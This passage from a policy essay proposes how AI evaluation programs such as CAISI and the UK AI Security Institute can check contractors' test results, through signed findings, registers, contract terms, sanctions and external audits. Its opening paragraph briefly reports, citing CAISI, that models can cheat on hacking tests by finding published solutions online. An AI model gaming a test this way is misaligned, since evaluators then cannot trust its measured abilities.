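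Models can also cheat on tests, as CAISI has described on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Suppose a model finds the published solution to a hacking exercise online instead of working it out. Staff who rerun the exercise with the same internet access may see the same success and conclude that the contractor was right. Someone has to read a record of what the model did to find the flaw, which takes much longer than comparing scores.

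Under the UK AI Security Institute's £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology tests, described in *AISI ChemBio*, the supplier writes the questions and grading rules and provides the expert answers and graders. If its chemists share a mistaken belief, the same error will affect all four, so comparing them won't reveal it. The institute gives detailed guidance on each piece of work, which helps if its own staff don't share the belief.

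A better check would be to ask outside specialists to answer some of the questions before they see the official answers. Five percent of that contract would be £47,500, enough for a modest exercise of this kind. The specialists should also identify anything an attacker would need to know that the questions don't cover, because regrading cannot reveal a missing question.

### A signed statement

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment explains in detail how its staff ran the tests, but names no author or approving official. A signing official could add a statement like this:

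> The program finds that version 3.1 of this model scores below our danger threshold for virology. [Contractor] wrote the questions, ran the test and graded the answers. Our staff regraded ten answers marked wrong, chosen at random, and found no errors. We did not check whether the questions cover everything an attacker would need to know, or whether the developer gave us the version it will release. We took both on trust. I had the authority and the staff to refuse this finding. I accept it for the program until [date] or until the model changes.
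>
> [Name, title and date]

The most useful part of the statement is the list of what the agency took on trust. If the FAA official who approved the MAX's safety findings had needed to list what the agency had not checked, the list might have included Boeing's four-second assumption. Some of CAISI's assumptions would belong in such a statement too. Two of the public tests it used to compare GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's models came from OpenAI. CAISI disclosed this, and there is no sign that the tests favored OpenAI, but readers should know whether anyone checked.

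A signature could also just give an agency someone to blame. Mark Forkner's lawyers said this had happened to him, though he had not approved MCAS. A junior official who signs 40 findings a year without time to read them would be in a similar position.

To prevent this, a program should ask for a signature only from someone who can refuse to give it. The official needs staff to do the checks, enough time before the deadline and protection from dismissal for refusing. If a manager overrules a refusal, the manager should sign instead. Under this rule, when the FAA's specialists refused to agree to the MAX's rudder-cable protection, a named manager would have had to sign the decision to go ahead. The official would be accountable for the checks in the statement and for choosing to trust the rest, but not for a contractor's well-hidden fraud.

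CAISI is poorly placed to offer such protection. According to ABC News, its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Anyone asked to sign a finding there might reasonably worry about refusing. High turnover also makes the written record more valuable, since a new director would otherwise have no way to know why a predecessor accepted a result.

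Even when signing works well, officials who expect to answer for mistakes may refuse borderline findings, and developers and other agencies would then wait longer. Letting officials record "insufficient evidence" would give them an honest alternative to refusing or approving.

### A register of findings

The FDA's public list of data-integrity notices names the laboratories whose studies the agency found unacceptable. The list has only four notices, dated from 2016 to 2025, so it omits Cetero. It also does not show which drugs relied on each laboratory. An AI register should let readers look up a contractor to see every finding that used its work, and look up a finding to see who contributed to it.

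Suppose a program learns in June that one contractor's graders had invented some of their results. The register lists four findings:

| Published finding | What it rests on | Immediate action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is below the virology threshold | The contractor's questions and grades | Notice that the finding is under review | Withdrawal, then a new test by staff |
| Model B is above the virology threshold | The contractor's grades and a separate staff test | Notice that the finding is under review | The finding stands on the staff test, with a correction |
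| Model C ranks fifth of 35 models | Fifteen tests, one graded by the contractor | Notice that the ranking is under review | Recalculation without that test |
| Model D cannot carry out a certain cyberattack | Another contractor's work | None | No change |

Without a register, staff would have to search old files or ask the contractor which findings it had worked on. The FDA had a similar problem after the Cetero inspections.

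Combined scores are the easiest findings to overlook when correcting an error. CAISI's overall ranking draws on 15 tests and 35 models. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and the more a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the more likely the model is to answer correctly. If a contractor wrongly failed one model on several questions, those questions would look harder than they are, which could slightly change the estimated ability of other models. Recalculating the ranking without the bad test is quick, but someone has to know that the ranking includes it.

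The program also needs deadlines. It could have two working days to warn every agency and developer that received the finding, two weeks to publish a notice, and 90 days to repeat the test or withdraw the finding. These numbers are suggestions, but even 90 days is far shorter than the FDA's delays of up to 23 months between an inspection and a public notice.

A contractor could fairly object that an early notice would damage its reputation before it could reply. The notice should therefore describe the finding as under review without accusing anyone, and the program should publish the outcome just as prominently if the data turn out to be sound. Waiting for a full investigation would be fairer to the contractor but would leave other agencies relying on a doubtful result.

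Some contractors, such as SecureBio, work for two governments. If such a contractor made a serious mistake, one government might discover it while the other went on using the contractor's tests. Contracts should let each government's program warn the other.

NIST, CAISI's parent body, has already had trouble with data from outside organizations. It funds a network of centers that help manufacturers, and it publishes figures on the benefits. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's inspector general found that poor oversight had made these figures unreliable, including 48 percent of the total sales reported by the centers it reviewed. Almost two years later, the inspector general recommended that NIST permanently remove data known to be unreliable about Ohio's center from its publications and website, according to Manufacturing Dive.

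Removing bad data stops new readers from relying on it, but people who have already used it may never learn why it disappeared. A register should keep a withdrawn finding visible, with the date and reason for withdrawal.

### Contract terms and sanctions

Officials can correct a finding only if the records still exist and the contractor has to hand them over. Federal contracts often let auditors examine a contractor's costs, but an AI evaluation program also needs access to the scientific records. The contract should require the contractor to keep every model answer, every grade and who gave it, every version of the questions, and every run it abandoned or repeated. Synapse Labs replaced valid blood measurements with results from a repeat analysis. An AI contractor could similarly run a test three times and report the score it preferred.

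Keeping the records for five years would match how long the FDA makes testing sites keep drug samples. Storing text is cheap, but attack code and answers about biology need secure storage, which is expensive. The contract should also let staff arrive unannounced and copy the records.

These rights have to cover subcontractors. According to Commerce OIG, six organizations worked under Ohio's center, and the state agency in charge had not checked whether the benefits they reported were valid. The EU's consortium on chemical and biological risks has three subcontractors.

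Sanctions should depend on what the contractor did and whether it owned up:

| Conduct | Possible response |
|---|---|
| An honest mistake that the contractor reports promptly | The contractor repeats the work at its own expense |
| Careless work, or a late report | Staff recheck its recent work and pause new orders for that kind of test |
| Refusal to hand over records | The program ends the contract and withdraws findings it cannot verify |
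| Falsified results | The program ends the contract, seeks to bar the company from bidding and refers the case to investigators |

The response to a reported mistake is deliberately mild, because a contractor that expected a severe penalty would have a strong reason not to report its mistakes. CAISI could already pause orders easily, since its agreements for chemical and biological testing do not require it to buy anything.

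Harsher penalties may be hard to impose when so few organizations can do the work. If CAISI barred one of its five contractors, it might lose its only source of a particular test. Suspending the contractor from one kind of test would limit the loss. The FAA did something similar when it stopped Boeing from certifying finished MAXs but let the company's unit continue other work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse, a government-supervised body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers. This would add another penalty, because an auditor that lost its accreditation could lose its private clients as well as its government work. The penalty would be weaker if developers could stay out, and the proposed fee scheme is optional for them.

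### Audits of the program itself

Someone outside a testing program should also review its mistakes, which largely did not happen at the FDA after the CRO cases. The Commerce Department's inspector general can audit CAISI and its contractors, since the inspector general's authority covers work done under contract (Commerce OIG, 2026). The office also takes hotline reports of wrongdoing from contractors' employees and investigates retaliation against them, according to Commerce OIG's *FY 2026 Congressional Submission* (2025).

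It is less clear whether Commerce OIG will audit AI testing. Its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) included two projects at NIST, on manufacturing awards and semiconductor subsidies, and none on AI testing, though the office expected to add projects during the year. The office chooses most of its work by risk, and CAISI's $10 million a year is less than 0.1 percent of the department's budget of about $11 billion. The office also planned to cut 21 positions. But a small program can still be audited. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports that a 2026 audit of NIST's database of software vulnerabilities found that the agency lacked sustainable ways to manage it.

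Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recently found that a Pentagon office that oversees the military's use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). A similar audit of CAISI could establish whether it has enough staff to check the results it accepts from contractors.

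The GAO depends on agencies to cooperate. It spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, handled data. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that four agencies gave the GAO incomplete information and two did not engage with it at all. One of the four was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

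In the UK, the head of the National Audit Office can examine whether departments spent money as Parliament intended, and reports directly to Parliament (National Audit Office (2024)). His remit includes the department that runs the AI Security Institute, and his office reported on the department's 2025–26 accounts in July 2026 (National Audit Office's *Science and innovation*). An audit of accounts can confirm that the department paid a contractor correctly, but a value-for-money study would be more likely to assess whether the tests were any good. The European Court of Auditors could do the same for the EU AI Office. It audits the Commission's spending and can inspect records on the premises of anyone paid from the EU budget.

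None of these auditors specializes in virology or cyberattacks, but they do not need that expertise to pick ten findings from a register and check that each has a signature, that staff did the checks it describes, and that the program met its deadlines. To assess the science, they could hire specialists with no ties to the program or the contractor, subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as evaluators.

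### Classified work and trade secrets

Some findings cannot be public, such as those from the classified process that a June 2026 executive order set up to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so developers may be unable to challenge results they haven't seen.

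The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on developers for money. But the Defense Department would choose them, and it includes the NSA, whose judgment they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers. An inspector general or the GAO could add an outside check if the administration gave the auditors the necessary clearances and access.

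The government has also kept the rules secret. In August 2026 it finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November a White House office refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Secrecy makes sense for dangerous test questions, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which official signs a finding or how soon the government must correct it.

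A register could therefore have a public part and a restricted part. The public entry would give the date, the responsible office and whether the finding still stands. The restricted file would hold the contractor's data, the questions and, where necessary, the official's name. If a test's existence had to stay secret, for instance because the model was unreleased, the program could delay the public entry but still warn everyone who had received the result.

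Developers' trade secrets may be easier to protect. In March 2026 NIST (2026) announced research on ways to evaluate AI while keeping developers' and data owners' information confidential. The project's software lets researchers analyze data without seeing or copying it, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026). An auditor might use it to look for identical grades in a contractor's work for two rival developers, much as the FDA compared Raptim's studies for different sponsors. The comparison could expose copied data without revealing either developer's secrets, but it would not detect grades invented separately for each developer.
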